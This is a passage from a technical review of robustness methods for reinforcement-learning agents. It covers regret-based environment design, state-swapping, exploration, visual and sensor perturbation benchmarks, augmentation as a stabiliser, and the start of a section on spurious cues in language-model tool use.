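The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see everything relevant. Suppose some levels hide the arch and switch off the light, so that the agent has to guess among four doors. Even the best policy has a worst-case regret of 0.75, ignoring discounting. A policy that guesses equally well there, but walks to a misplaced light half the time in other levels, has a regret of only 0.5 in those levels. Its worst-case regret is still 0.75, so it is already optimal under minimax regret and training need not correct it. Heavy noise on the arch channel would create the same kind of unavoidable regret.

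An adversary that chose levels for their low returns would do worse, because it would favour unsolvable levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner, the maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. For most training mixtures, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the levels that the adversary kept, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary task. An unsolvable level has zero regret, so an adversary with accurate regret estimates would not favour it.

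### Three mazes and the share of distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three mazes. The table shows the share of distinguishing levels that agents needed under domain randomisation, which draws new levels from a fixed mixture throughout training.

| Maze | Ordinary level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
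| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, and other agents trained on none or on only distinguishing levels. Every agent trained with PPO, for 200 million steps in the cheese mazes and 400 million in Keys and Chests. The tests used 256 distinguishing levels. Agents that did badly in the tests had still learned the ordinary levels. They went to the corner, ran to the dish or hoarded keys, so they had kept their skills but learned the wrong goal.

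Cheese in the Corner may need a larger share of distinguishing levels than Cheese on a Dish because the mouse has more to learn from them. In ordinary Dish levels, the cheese can be anywhere, so the mouse already knows how to reach any part of a maze and only has to change its target. In ordinary Corner levels, the mouse always goes to the same place, so it must also learn to reach other places. The experiments don't test this explanation.

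Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped misgeneralising when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, since longer training should reduce $\varepsilon$. With smaller shares of distinguishing levels, even 1,500 million steps of domain randomisation did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

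The distinguishing levels must also differ enough from the rest. One variant of Cheese in the Corner restricted the cheese to a square region around the corner. Domain randomisation scored low for every size of region, and the regret-based methods worked only in some cases. Langosco and colleagues found a similar weakness when they moved the cheese only a short distance.

### What regret-based methods added

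The regret-based methods belong to unsupervised environment design, in which a program adapts the training levels to the agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two of them:

- PLR⊥ keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It samples new levels from the ordinary training mixture, estimates the agent's regret in them, and keeps those with the highest estimates. The agent trains only on levels from the store.
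- ACCEL does the same but also makes altered copies of the levels it has just used, with 12 random edits each, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point.

In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could copy a distinguishing level but not turn an ordinary level into one.

Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in each level. A practical estimate is the highest return any agent has achieved there so far during training. For comparison, the experimenters computed the true maximum with a search algorithm, which is possible in a small maze but not in most real tasks.

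In most cases, the adversary chose distinguishing levels far more often than they appeared in the original mixture. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method still worked when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL with the true maximum was robust in all three mazes at every positive share tested. Judging by the settings, only about 16 of the 1.6 million levels sampled in a cheese maze would have been distinguishing at the lowest share, 0.001%. ACCEL could edit those levels to make more of them, whereas PLR⊥ could only reuse them.

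Other methods failed at very low shares, because an adversary can't repeat a level it has never found. When the experimenters moved the cheese around a fixed maze, some agents trained with these methods reached it in most places but missed it in a few.

The kind of edit also matters. ACCEL did worse when its last edit usually put the cheese back on the dish or in the corner. When the last edit placed the cheese at random, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even with no distinguishing levels in the original mixture. That result depends on someone having made the cheese's position editable.

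The practical estimate showed a more serious weakness in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL using it did worse than domain randomisation. Suppose a mouse always gathers all ten keys first and then has time to open only one of three chests. If it has never opened more than one chest in that level, its estimated regret is about zero, although a better policy could open all three. Chests are much scarcer in distinguishing levels, so the mouse rarely gets a high return there by luck. The adversary therefore undervalued the levels that the agent needed, and ACCEL's extra freedom seems to have made the error worse.

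Regret-based training also took longer than domain randomisation, about 80 minutes per run in the cheese mazes compared with 40, because the adversary needs extra episodes to estimate regret.

### Six channels for one dish

The 1% threshold in Cheese on a Dish comes from the encoding with six dish channels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the experiment with different numbers of dish channels. When the cheese and the dish had one channel each, all the methods were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding dish channels made agents trained with domain randomisation significantly more likely to follow the dish. The regret-based methods performed about as well as before, and their adversaries still found distinguishing levels at nearly the same rate.

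This agrees with the linear example in which six copies of a marker received 6/7 of the total weight, though these are deep networks and the comparison is only qualitative. It also means the trainer could weaken the marker without noise, by removing the duplicate channels.

This is the only one of the three mazes where marker jitter makes sense, and only if all the dish channels share the same random draw. The experiment didn't include jitter, so the thresholds are at best a rough guide to how often a trainer should apply it, especially because a misplaced picture of a dish harms the mouse less than a misplaced dish.

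### New situations from stored experience

Environment design needs a simulator that can build new levels. RSC-SAC, a method by Ding and colleagues, builds them from stored experience instead. It assumes that a hidden cause, or confounder, links parts of the state. In the Brightness task, for example, human activity links daylight to heavy traffic, although daylight itself does not affect the number of cars. After training, the hidden cause may change and break the link.

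They call their model a robust state-confounded Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises its worst-case return over a range of possible behaviours of the hidden cause. Ordinary robust reinforcement learning instead allows for general errors in the transitions between states, whatever their cause.

To show that robustness to general errors differs from robustness to spurious cues, Ding and colleagues construct a problem with one important decision. Normally, action A leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and action B leads to nothing. If a hidden switch flips, the outcomes are reversed. The switch never flips in training, and an agent that is robust only to general errors always chooses A. If the switch can flip with probability 3/4 at test time, this agent's average later reward can fall to a quarter of the maximum. An agent that chooses between A and B by a coin toss would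 average half the maximum, however often the switch flips.

Over $T$ steps, the gap is $(T-1)/4$. They claim a gap of at least $T/8$ whenever the flip probability can change by more than 1/2, but their proof uses a change of 3/4. If the largest change allowed is 0.6, their example gives a gap of only $0.1(T-1)$, which is less than $T/8$. The better policy only hedges, and the problem contains no true cue, so the theorem doesn't show that a robust agent will switch from a marker to the right feature.

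The algorithm doesn't solve this worst-case problem directly. Instead, it makes the swap described earlier, replacing a random number $i$ in a stored state $s$ with the value from another state $s_k$, chosen from a batch by

$$k = \arg\max_k \frac{(s^i - s^i_k)^2}{\sum_{j \ne i} (s^j - s^j_k)^2}.$$

The numerator favours a large change in the chosen number, and the denominator favours a state that is otherwise similar. A learned model predicts the outcome of the swap. It includes a causal graph (a table of which inputs affect which outputs) and a penalty that encourages it to use few connections.

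The eight driving and robot-arm tasks contain two kinds of correlation. In four of them, one of the two correlated variables is irrelevant to the task, as in Lift, where a cube is green on the left of the table and red on the right. This kind is the closest match to a marker. In the other four, both variables matter, as in Stack, where the cube and the plate it belongs on are always on the same side of the table during training. The results table shows average rewards after the correlation changed, scaled so that plain SAC scores 1 in training conditions.

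| Kind of correlation | Plain SAC | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|
| With something irrelevant (Brightness, CarType, Lift, Wipe) | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Between two relevant things (Behavior, Crossing, Stack, Door) | 0.32 | 0.86 |

RSC-SAC lost little reward under the training conditions, where it averaged about 0.98. The noise methods, which did badly after the shift, also reduced reward before it. Gaussian noise lowered it to 0.78 on Crossing and 0.79 on CarType.

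Mixing parts of stored states is not enough. MoCoDA, an earlier method that also recombines them, averaged about 0.25 after the shift, below plain SAC's 0.40. It normally relies on a known causal graph, but here it had to use an approximate one. Removing the causal graph from RSC-SAC cut its reward on Behavior from 1.02 to 0.51, so much of the benefit seems to come from correctly predicting the consequences of a swap.

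Ding and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, penalising the weights in the first layer of plain SAC. This made the agent more robust to correlations with irrelevant features, but not to correlations between relevant features. In the linear model, noise on an input acts as a similar penalty, which is some reason to expect random perturbation to help more with irrelevant features too.

However, RSC-SAC would have trouble in the door grid. If the state lists the positions of the arch and the light, which are always equal in training, the learned model can predict the reward equally well from either. The penalty pushes the model to keep only one, and nothing in the data favours the arch. If the model keeps the light, it will predict a reward for following a misplaced light, and the altered data will strengthen the agent's habit of following the light.

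Lift avoids this problem because the cube's colour shows only which side of the table it is on, while the robot arm needs its exact position. The method is therefore better suited to cues that only partly match the goal. Ding and colleagues tested it on states of 12 to 110 numbers and left images to future work.

### Training in states that the agent doesn't need

An agent can also meet new situations by exploring more of its existing training levels. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) studied whether training in states off the best path helps agents in new levels.

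Their simplest example is a cross-shaped grid with a goal in the middle. Each of the four training levels has its own background colour and starts the agent at the end of a different arm. An agent that goes straight to the goal moves down on one colour, left on another, and so on, so it can choose correctly from the colour alone. But the agent can also move between the ends of neighbouring arms. If it trains in all four positions on all four backgrounds, each colour occurs equally often with each correct action and no longer predicts which action is correct.

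Over 100 training runs with different random seeds, plain PPO learned the four levels perfectly but failed on a white background. Agents that trained in the extra positions generalised far better, without anyone having to identify the colour as a spurious cue or alter an observation. Weltevrede and colleagues call this implicit data augmentation, because the extra states work like recoloured copies of one another.

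The extra states can make the agent's value estimates less accurate. After a random detour, the next state may be one where the agent has rarely tried the best action, so DQN's estimate for that state is poor, and so is the training target built on it. In Four Rooms, a grid of connected rooms where the agent has to reach a goal, adding random steps to DQN's store of experience barely changed training performance and slightly improved performance on new levels, but raised the average error in the value estimates. Poor targets may also create new spurious links, because the network has to fit wrong values to particular combinations of colour and position.

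Their remedy, Explore-Go, starts each training episode with a period of exploration of random length. The algorithm discards this part and treats wherever the agent ends up as the start of a normal episode. The agent then follows its usual policy from there, so it learns what happens when it tries to reach the goal.

The main test used 200 training levels of Four Rooms and 200 new ones with different combinations of doorways and goal positions. Explore-Go improved performance on the new levels with both DQN and PPO, although PPO did worse in training. The comparison included the discarded steps, so Explore-Go achieved this while learning from less data. Another method, which explored throughout training, visited a larger fraction of the possible states and actions but had larger value errors and generalised less well. Increasing DQN's exploration had the same drawbacks.

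Explore-Go also helped in a first-person maze, where the agent sees only what is in front of it. With PPO, it needs a second agent to explore, which adds computation. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't fully separate the effects of wider coverage and more accurate values, and that most of their tasks involve reaching a place. Only the cross-shaped grid had a known spurious cue, so the gains elsewhere may have other causes.

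Exploration removes the colour cue because colour is linked to action only on the best path. In the door grid, however, the light is on the arched door in every state of every training level, so exploration cannot separate them. Explore-Go would give the agent more practice at reaching the arched door, but no reason to prefer the arch to the light.

### What the trainer must know

The methods require different things of the trainer. The last column of the table is for the case where the light is on the arched door in every original training level.

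| Method | Knowledge of the cue | Other needs | Effect in the door grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw of the marker channel | Every channel that shows it | A visible true cue | Makes the light unreliable |
| Domain randomisation | None, if the levels already separate cue and goal often enough | A level generator and a correct reward | None |
| PLR⊥ | None, if a few levels separate them | The same, plus good regret estimates | None |
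| ACCEL with free edits | Which objects the edits should move | The same as PLR⊥ | Separates them if the edits move the lamp |
| RSC-SAC | None about which number is the cue | A short state description and an accurate model | Could favour either cue |
| Explore-Go | None | A way to explore | None |

Jitter requires the most specific knowledge but is the simplest to implement. If the trainer knows that the lamp is a marker and where it appears in the observation, a few lines of code are enough. A trainer who doesn't suspect the lamp probably won't jitter it, but regret-based training can still correct the agent as long as some training levels happen to move the lamp. Free edits fall in between. The trainer doesn't need to know that the lamp is misleading but must think of moving it, and may well leave it attached to the arch if they don't suspect a problem.

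Jitter can also work with a reward that is correct only in ordinary levels. Suppose the designer wants the agent to choose the arch but, for convenience, has written code that rewards entering whichever door is under the lamp. This works in every ordinary level, because the lamp is over the arched door. If the trainer moves the lamp to a square door, the code rewards the wrong door, and both domain randomisation and regret-based training will teach the agent to follow the light. Jitter changes only where the lamp appears in the agent's observations. The lamp itself stays over the arched door, so the code still rewards choosing the arch.

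## Tests of augmented agents under changed visuals and sensors

A trainer who can't build new levels can still train an agent on altered observations and then measure its score when the visuals or sensor readings change. These tests rarely include a planted marker, so a good score shows that the agent coped with the change but not which cue it follows. A good score also means less when the test resembles the training perturbation. For example, a new colour is a weaker test than a tilted camera for an agent trained on random colours.

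### What the older benchmarks measure

Procgen scores agents on newly generated levels of its video games. The DMControl Generalization Benchmark changes the colours or plays a video in the background of simulated control tasks, such as making a figure walk. The Distracting Control Suite adds distractions, including camera movement, to the same family of tasks.

Procgen's test levels differ from its training levels in both appearance and scene composition, as Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) point out in *KAGE-Bench*. RAD's average advantage over plain PPO on Procgen therefore doesn't show which kind of change the augmentation helped with.

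The control benchmarks keep the task the same, so their scores better isolate the effect of vision. But random convolution trains an agent on strange colours and textures, so a test with new ones is a similar shift. The ball-catching task, where the floor-texture gap nearly closed, is one such test. Camera changes are a different kind of shift, and PIE-G, the image-based method that Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed, lost far more of its score under severe camera changes than under new colours.

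### One visual change at a time

KAGE-Bench separates these changes. Its environment is a side-scrolling game in which the agent runs right over uneven ground, and the trainer can set the background, lighting, colours and other visual features independently. Cherepanov and colleagues built 34 pairs of training and test conditions from it. They describe the conditions in each pair as having the same physics and reward and differing in exactly one visual parameter, though one pair changes both the agent's shape and colour.

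For each pair of conditions, ten PPO agents trained for 25 million steps and were regularly tested under both conditions. Each agent had a small convolutional network that received one colour image at a time, with no memory of earlier frames. None of these agents trained with augmentation, so the results show which changes a remedy would have to handle.

An agent succeeds if it travels 490 units within 500 steps. Even a near-perfect run covers only about 500 units, so an agent that loses little more than ten steps fails. With the default settings, the agent earns 0.2 for each unit of new ground and loses 0.1 per step, 5 for a step without horizontal movement and 10 for a step on which it presses jump. Good agents therefore jump only when they have to. A policy that moves right and presses jump on every step, whatever the screen shows, succeeds in 59% of episodes but has a return of about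 −5,000, nearly all of it from the jump penalty.

| What changes after training | Pairs | Success before | Success after | Loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 2% |
| Moving distractors | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 4% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 30% |
| Colour of the ground | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 4% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 21% |
| Image filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 12% |

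Under filters and lighting effects, the agents succeeded less often than the policy that does not use the screen image. They still covered most of the distance, so they could still run. They probably stopped recognising obstacles and got stuck against them. The figures for the hue filter, which shifts every colour halfway round the colour wheel, fit this explanation. The agents covered 347 units on average, so they lost about 153 steps. If they stood still on those steps, the penalties would come to about 765 points, which would account for most of their return of −856.

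Several changes, each made alone, brought success close to zero. Replacing a black background with random noise lowered it from 0.90 to 0.01, and removing all colour lowered it from 1.00 to 0.02. When the agent's figure was a teal circle, adding seven identical shapes lowered success from 0.75 to 0.06. In one comparison, adding other game characters left success unchanged at 0.80. Two of the filters resemble common training perturbations. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 100, on pixels that run from 0 to 255, lowered success from 0.90 to 0.13, and fresh colour jitter at every step lowered it from 0.80 to 0.07.

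Some of these gaps may be impossible to close. A filter that brightens the image until different colours become identical destroys information that no training can recover from a single frame. Training agents with each filter on would show how much success is still possible, but in all nine filter pairs the agents trained without filters. A gap under the hue filter is a clearer sign of reliance on colour, because shifting all the hues leaves most of the image's information intact.

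Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after a trial with the same kind of PPO agent, so the average gaps describe these pairs and not visual changes in general. They also recorded each agent's best score at any point in training, separately for the two conditions. A trainer who doesn't have the test condition can't tell which checkpoint scores best on it, and would probably get a lower score.

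Several training scores have a mean of 0.90 with a standard error of 0.10, which is what ten runs produce when nine succeed completely and one fails completely. Some agents thus never learned the original task, so a method that only made training more reliable would also raise the test averages.

### The policy that a picture produces

Cherepanov and colleagues explain formally why a gap in one of their pairs must come from how the agent responds to the image. Let $\xi$ stand for one way of drawing the game and $O_\xi(o \mid s)$ for the probability of image $o$ in state $s$. A policy $\pi$ without memory then chooses actions in that state with probability

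$$\pi_\xi(a \mid s) = \sum_o \pi(a \mid o)\,O_\xi(o \mid s).$$

They prove that running $\pi$ on these images gives the same distribution of states, actions and returns as running $\pi_\xi$ directly on the states. Changing the visuals is therefore equivalent to replacing one state-based policy with another in an unchanged game. The same reasoning applies to jitter at acting time, because jitter also changes only $O_\xi$.

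However, the formula averages over images separately at each step, which can be wrong when one random draw lasts a whole episode. Suppose an agent must step east twice, and it steps east when the background is purple and west when it is lime. The agent succeeds in a quarter of episodes if the game picks a colour at random for every step, but in half of them if it picks one colour per episode. In both cases, the averaged policy steps in each direction with probability one half. KAGE-Bench draws background colours once per episode, so the theorem holds for each colour separately, and the resulting returns should then be averaged.

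Scores on a mixture of backgrounds can also be misleading. In one experiment, Cherepanov and colleagues trained agents on a black background and tested them on growing sets of colours that still included black. An agent that always succeeds on black and always fails elsewhere would score 0.5 on a set of two colours and 0.2 on a set of five. Its score would fall only because black made up a smaller share of the test.

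### Varied backgrounds in training

Comparing two of the background pairs comes close to testing jitter. In both pairs, the game draws a purple, lime or indigo background at random for each test episode. Agents trained only on black fell from a success rate of 0.90 to 0.01. Agents trained on red, green and blue, also drawn at random for each episode, fell from 0.80 to 0.65. This second training condition meets the definition of jitter, because redrawing the background colour changes only the observation.

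The background's colour never indicated what to do, so it was not a marker. The agents had to learn to tolerate a distraction, whereas an agent in the door grid has to give up a cue that works. The test was also similar to training, since the new backgrounds were still plain colours. None of the pairs combines varied backgrounds in training with a different kind of change in the test, such as new lighting, so these results don't show whether the benefit carries over to other visual changes.

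Training on a single background can be enough if it contains some variety. When agents trained with one background picture were tested on another, their scores fell from 0.94 to 0.85 with one kind of figure and from 0.97 to 0.89 with another. With three training pictures, the drop disappeared. Plain black seems to be an unusually poor training background, perhaps because everything that isn't black then matters to the agent. A picture has many colours that the agent must learn to ignore, and it scrolls as the agent runs, so even one picture puts varied backgrounds behind the same obstacles.

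### RAD on eight difficult pairs

Cherepanov and colleagues also tested augmented agents on eight of the most difficult pairs. The version of RAD that worked combined PPO with colour cutout, which covers part of the image with a randomly coloured rectangle. The table shows the average return under the test conditions.

| Change after training | Plain PPO | RAD with colour cutout |
|---|---|---|
| Black background to noise | −1,979 | −304 |
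| Black background to purple | −1,489 | −261 |
| Seven shapes that look like the agent | −618 | −191 |
| Four coloured lights | −757 | −535 |
| Much brighter image | −632 | −323 |
| All hues shifted by 180 degrees | −856 | −683 |
| Bright light in the centre | −1,071 | −577 |
| Cyan ground to red | −280 | −605 |

RAD did better on seven of the eight, but its returns remained far below the roughly −10 to −13 it reached in training. Its success rates also remained low, rising from 0.06 to 0.34 with the lookalike shapes, from 0.04 to 0.23 with the lights, from 0.04 to 0.16 with the brighter image, and only from 0.01 to 0.03 with the hue shift.

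The gains were generally larger on tests that more closely resembled the training patches. Of these four tests, success rose most with lookalike shapes and coloured lights, which add coloured regions to part of the image, as cutout does. It hardly rose under a hue shift, which changes every colour at once and adds no new shapes.

The ground is the exception, with success falling from 0.32 under plain PPO to 0.04 under RAD. This may be because the ground was always cyan in training while the random patches came in many colours. An agent could learn that cyan is ground and any other coloured area is clutter, and so ignore red ground. The hue result is consistent with this, because a 180-degree shift turns the environment's default cyan ground red. Cherepanov and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, perturbing everything except one feature made the agent rely more on that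 feature, and adding noise to every channel except the marker carries the same risk.

Improvement on seven of the eight pairs is less impressive given how the pairs were selected. Plain PPO's success rate on those seven was between 0.01 and 0.06, so another method's could hardly have been lower. Only on the ground pair, where plain PPO's rate was 0.32, could success drop much, and it did drop there. The returns are more informative because plain PPO's returns could have been much worse.

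It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from augmentation. RAD reached a success rate of 1.00 under all eight training conditions, while plain PPO averaged 0.84 and reached only 0.60 in one pair. Colour cutout may have made learning more stable, but differences in the code could also have contributed, because the RAD agents ran on a separate PyTorch implementation while the plain PPO agents used JAX. Running the PyTorch version without augmentation would separate the effect of augmentation from that of the code.

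The other augmented agents (RAD with random cropping and resizing, DrQ, SVEA and a method called CURL) didn't learn the game, with training success rates of about 0.01. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that shifting or cropping the image hides where things are on the screen, which the agent needs to know to time its jumps. In sample images, cropping sometimes removes the agent from view. Their explanation is plausible for RAD, because its colour version learned well. It is less certain for DrQ, SVEA and CURL, because they also use a different family of learning algorithms and the comparison has no unaugmented version of them. The results are therefore weak evidence of how SVEA would perform with colour jitter or with a redraw of one channel.

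### Noise in the sensors

Many robots receive a list of sensor readings instead of an image, so the relevant changes are noise, bias and delay. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared robust learning methods under 273 test conditions. Robust methods beat standard ones by 10.3 points on average under the mildest changes and by 5.1 under the most severe, on a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores for each task.

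These averages are not about sensor noise. They come from a set of 220 conditions that change the physics or interfere with the agent's actions, for example by altering gravity, friction or the strength of the motors. The sensor tests are in a separate set for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 readings. Chen and colleagues used five perturbations, each with agents that learned by interacting with the environment and with agents that learned from recorded data:

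| Perturbation of the readings | Strength |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise scaled to each reading | 0.10 of the reading's usual standard deviation |
| Gaussian noise, the same for all readings | Standard deviation 0.10 |
| Uniform noise, the same for all readings | Between −0.10 and 0.10 |
| Deliberate attack, mild | No reading moves by more than 0.02 |
| Deliberate attack, stronger | No reading moves by more than 0.05 |

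Noise scaled to each reading's normal variation disturbs all readings in proportion. Noise of equal size can hide a reading that normally varies by 0.05 and barely affect one that varies by 5. The uniform noise has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so it is milder than the Gaussian noise listed above it. An attack searches for the small change that most alters the agent's chosen action, so it can do more harm than random noise of the same size.

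ATLA-SA did best under these changes among the agents that learned by interaction. It trains the agent against a second learner that alters the agent's observations and earns reward when the agent does badly. It also penalises the policy for changing its output between an observation and the worst nearby one. DrAC's penalty is similar but uses a random alteration instead of the worst one.

This gain came under a shift similar to those in training. For Hopper, the training opponent could move each normalised reading by up to 0.075. If the test attacks use the same scale, both were weaker than the attacks the agent had trained against. ATLA-SA also has a memory of 100 steps, so it can average out noise that changes at every step.

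The comparison with plain PPO is also uneven, because ATLA-SA trained for about 5 million steps and PPO for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept these step counts from the original ATLA experiments. The result therefore reflects the whole method and doesn't isolate the effect of altering observations. The library does not include RAD, DrAC or SVEA, and the Hopper comparison has no method that only adds random sensor noise during training.

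There is some evidence that training on altered observations helps with other changes. ATLA-SA also led under interference with the agent's actions. A cleaner comparison comes from learning with recorded data, where a version of ATLA made a small gain of 3.8 points over its base algorithm on the physics and action tests (95% interval 0.8 to 6.4), with the same number of updates. RSC-IQL, a version of Ding and colleagues' state-swapping method for recorded data, changed the score by −0.1 points (interval −2.7 to 2.1). That method aims to break misleading correlations, so there was little reason to expect it to help a robot with weaker motors.

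Across the tests, methods did not reliably do best on the kind of change they were meant to address. Chen and colleagues combined several changes on Hopper and on a task where a robot arm pushes an object, and the strongest methods fell below half of their normal scores on both. Changes in the physics did the most harm on both tasks. On Hopper, the next most harmful change was delay, which alone lowered scores by about two-thirds, probably because a late correction makes the robot fall. On the arm task, it was moving the goal, which lowered scores by about a quarter. The arm task also included sensor noise at 0.125 of each reading's standard deviation. Random noise on readings would not prepare an agent for a delay, since a delayed reading can be accurate but describe an earlier moment.

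### A robot policy under blur and brightness

Chen and colleagues also tested a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. They fine-tuned the model, π0.5, on demonstrations of a two-armed robot putting a battery into a computer mouse. Then they tested it in a simulator with eight kinds of change, including altered images, command noise and different gravity.

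At the strongest settings, the model kept 95% of its normal performance under changed gravity but only 33% under image blur. Brightening the images barely lowered its performance, although it changed the pixels about seven times as much as blur did. The amount of pixel change therefore poorly predicts how much a perturbation will harm performance. Blur removes the fine edges that a robot needs to place a small battery, while brightening can leave them visible.

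The result also contrasts with KAGE-Bench, where a strong increase in brightness cut the success rate from 0.90 to 0.04. The KAGE agents had small networks and trained in a game whose lighting never changed. A large model has usually been pretrained on much more varied images, which may explain its tolerance, though the tasks and brightness settings differ too. The choice of jitter therefore depends on what the agent has already learned. Adding brightness jitter to this model's training would address a change it already handles and would not fix its problem with blur.

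The experiment measured how closely the model's joint movements tracked a recorded demonstration, not how often it inserted the battery. The tests ran in simulation, with realistic values for delay and command noise based on measurements from the real robot. The results show where such a policy is vulnerable, but not whether training on blurred images would fix the problem, because the experiment didn't compare versions of the model with and without augmentation.

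An agent can also score well on a task and still have serious faults. In another simulated test, a robot arm had to open a drawer under altered physical conditions. Agents trained with domain randomisation and with a safety-focused method both succeeded in 99.6% of episodes. But the agent trained with domain randomisation exceeded its limit on joint strain in every episode, while the safety-focused one exceeded it in 16%.

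### Stability in place of invariance

Augmentation is usually thought to work by teaching the agent to ignore whatever the trainer varies. Cetin, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, tested this for random shifts, which move the whole image by a few pixels. They used DrQ-v2, a successor to DrQ, on a task where a simulated cheetah learns to run. The camera moves with the cheetah, so the cheetah's position in the image hardly varies and learning to tolerate shifts has no obvious use.

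The agents learned well with random shifts but failed to make consistent progress without them. When the experimenters switched the shifts off after 500,000 steps, performance did not fall and even seemed to rise slightly, so the agents needed the shifts early in training but not later. The test used five random seeds and measured performance on the training task, so it doesn't show how the agents would handle changed visuals.

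To find out what the shifts did, Cetin and colleagues recorded 15,000 steps of random behaviour and trained agents only on these recordings. They separated three parts of learning: collecting experience, estimating the value of actions, and improving the policy. Shifts helped only when applied to value estimation. The table shows the resulting agents' returns. For comparison, the best recorded episode had a return of 10.8.

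| How the agent learned values | Return |
|---|---|
| From images, with random shifts | 86.5 |
| From images, without shifts | 9.2 |
| From joint positions and similar readings, without shifts | 79.1 |
| From images, with image layers copied from the shifted agent and frozen | 77.6 |
| From images, with random image layers and frozen | 43.6 |
| From images, without shifts, with rescaled rewards | 38.6 |
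| From images, without shifts, counting ten steps of reward at a time | 36.5 |

The agent without shifts fitted its training targets with about a tenth of the error of the agent with shifts. But those targets contain the network's own estimates, which are random at the start, so the agent without shifts learned to reproduce its own early errors. Its estimates had little relation to the rewards that the recorded behaviour earned. Cetin and colleagues call this catastrophic self-overfitting. They attribute it to the combination of learning only from such targets, a flexible image network without regularization, and rewards that are small and rare at first.

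The other rows of the table support this account. Freezing the image layers prevents them from adapting to the errors, and even random frozen layers gave a return of 43.6. Larger rewards, or more steps of real reward in each target, strengthened the reward signal relative to the network's own estimates. These changes recovered much of the lost performance, although none of them trains the agent to tolerate a shifted image.

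Random shifts seem to help by smoothing the updates to the image layers. A convolutional network produces feature maps, grids that show where in the image the network detects each feature. Without shifts, neighbouring points in these maps received very different corrections, and the features became jagged too. Cetin and colleagues measure this with a discontinuity score,

$$\mathrm{ND}(z) = \frac{1}{CHW}\sum_{c,i,j} \frac{D(z)_{ijc}}{z_{ijc}^2},$$

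where $z$ is a set of $C$ maps of height $H$ and width $W$, and $D$ is the expected squared rate of change in a random direction at each point. A smooth map has a low score. When the trainer moves the image slightly at each update, corrections meant for one point fall on its neighbours as well, which evens them out.

They then built this smoothing into the network as a layer that mixes nearby corrections and adjusts its own strength during training. Without augmentation, agents using this method, A-LIX, outperformed the previous best methods on the DeepMind Control suite and on a version of Atari with limited training data. This suggests that smoothing could provide the benefit of random shifts, at least for learning the training task.

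This account applies to shifting an image, and channel jitter may work differently. Redrawing a marker channel doesn't spread corrections over neighbouring pixels in the other channels, so we have less reason to expect it to stabilise learning. If KAGE-Bench's explanation for the failed agents is right, the benefit of shifts also depends on the task, because the running cheetah stays in nearly the same place on the screen, whereas the platform game requires accurate positions.

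A trainer also cannot safely switch off marker jitter halfway through training. In the earlier linear example with $t = 0.25$, unlimited jitter leads to weights of 0.80 on the true cue and 0 on the marker. If the jitter then stops, the expected error is $(1 - w_T - w_M)^2 + 0.25\,w_T^2$. Its slope with respect to the marker's weight is $-2(1 - 0.80) = -0.4$, so further training increases that weight. Eventually the model relies entirely on the marker again, because the marker is now the clearer cue. The slope is zero, and the marker's weight stays at zero, only if the true cue is perfectly clear. The trainer would not notice the change from training performance, which would improve slightly as the agent returned to using the marker.

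An experiment on marker jitter should therefore include a group trained without jitter but stabilised another way, for example with a smoothing layer like the one in A-LIX. If both groups learn the task equally well but only the jittered agents still choose the arched door when the light moves, better optimisation can't explain the difference. Another group could stop receiving jitter partway through training and then be tested regularly with the light moved, to measure whether and how fast reliance on the marker returns.

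## Cue experiments with language-model agents

A language-model agent reads and writes text, and some of the text it writes calls tools such as a web search. Reinforcement learning can teach it to choose tools based on a tag in the prompt instead of the question, much as the agent in the door grid follows the light. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted such tags and varied how reliable one of them was. Varying the reliability is closer to jittering a planted marker than the noise experiments by Ding and colleagues are, although Yang and colleagues didn't propose it as a remedy.

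### What replaces a channel in text

A text agent observes one long sequence of tokens (word pieces). In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) list its contents as the conversation, the names and descriptions of the available tools, and the outputs of earlier tool calls. The hidden state includes what the user really wants and whether each service is working.

The nearest thing to a channel is a slot in the template that a program fills in before the model reads the prompt.

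| Part of the text | Possible spurious cue | Matching perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Header or tag | A "web index" label on every question that needs a search | Attach the label at random |
| Layout | The goal always comes after the list of actions | Shuffle the order, or switch between tags and plain sentences |
| Tool description | The tool with the fastest-sounding name is usually right | Rename the tools |
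| Tool output | The first result is always correct | Reorder the results, or return an error |

Changing a label or the layout usually leaves the right action unchanged, but corrupting a tool's output can remove information the agent needs. Text often contains several copies of the same cue, and the agent can see the whole conversation, so a trainer should normally apply the same random draw to every copy and keep it for the whole conversation.

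A lit cell has no meaning for an untrained network, but a text cue can already have meaning for a language model before reinforcement learning starts, because the model's pretraining text includes phrases like "web index" near discussions of searching.

### A tag that triggers needless searches

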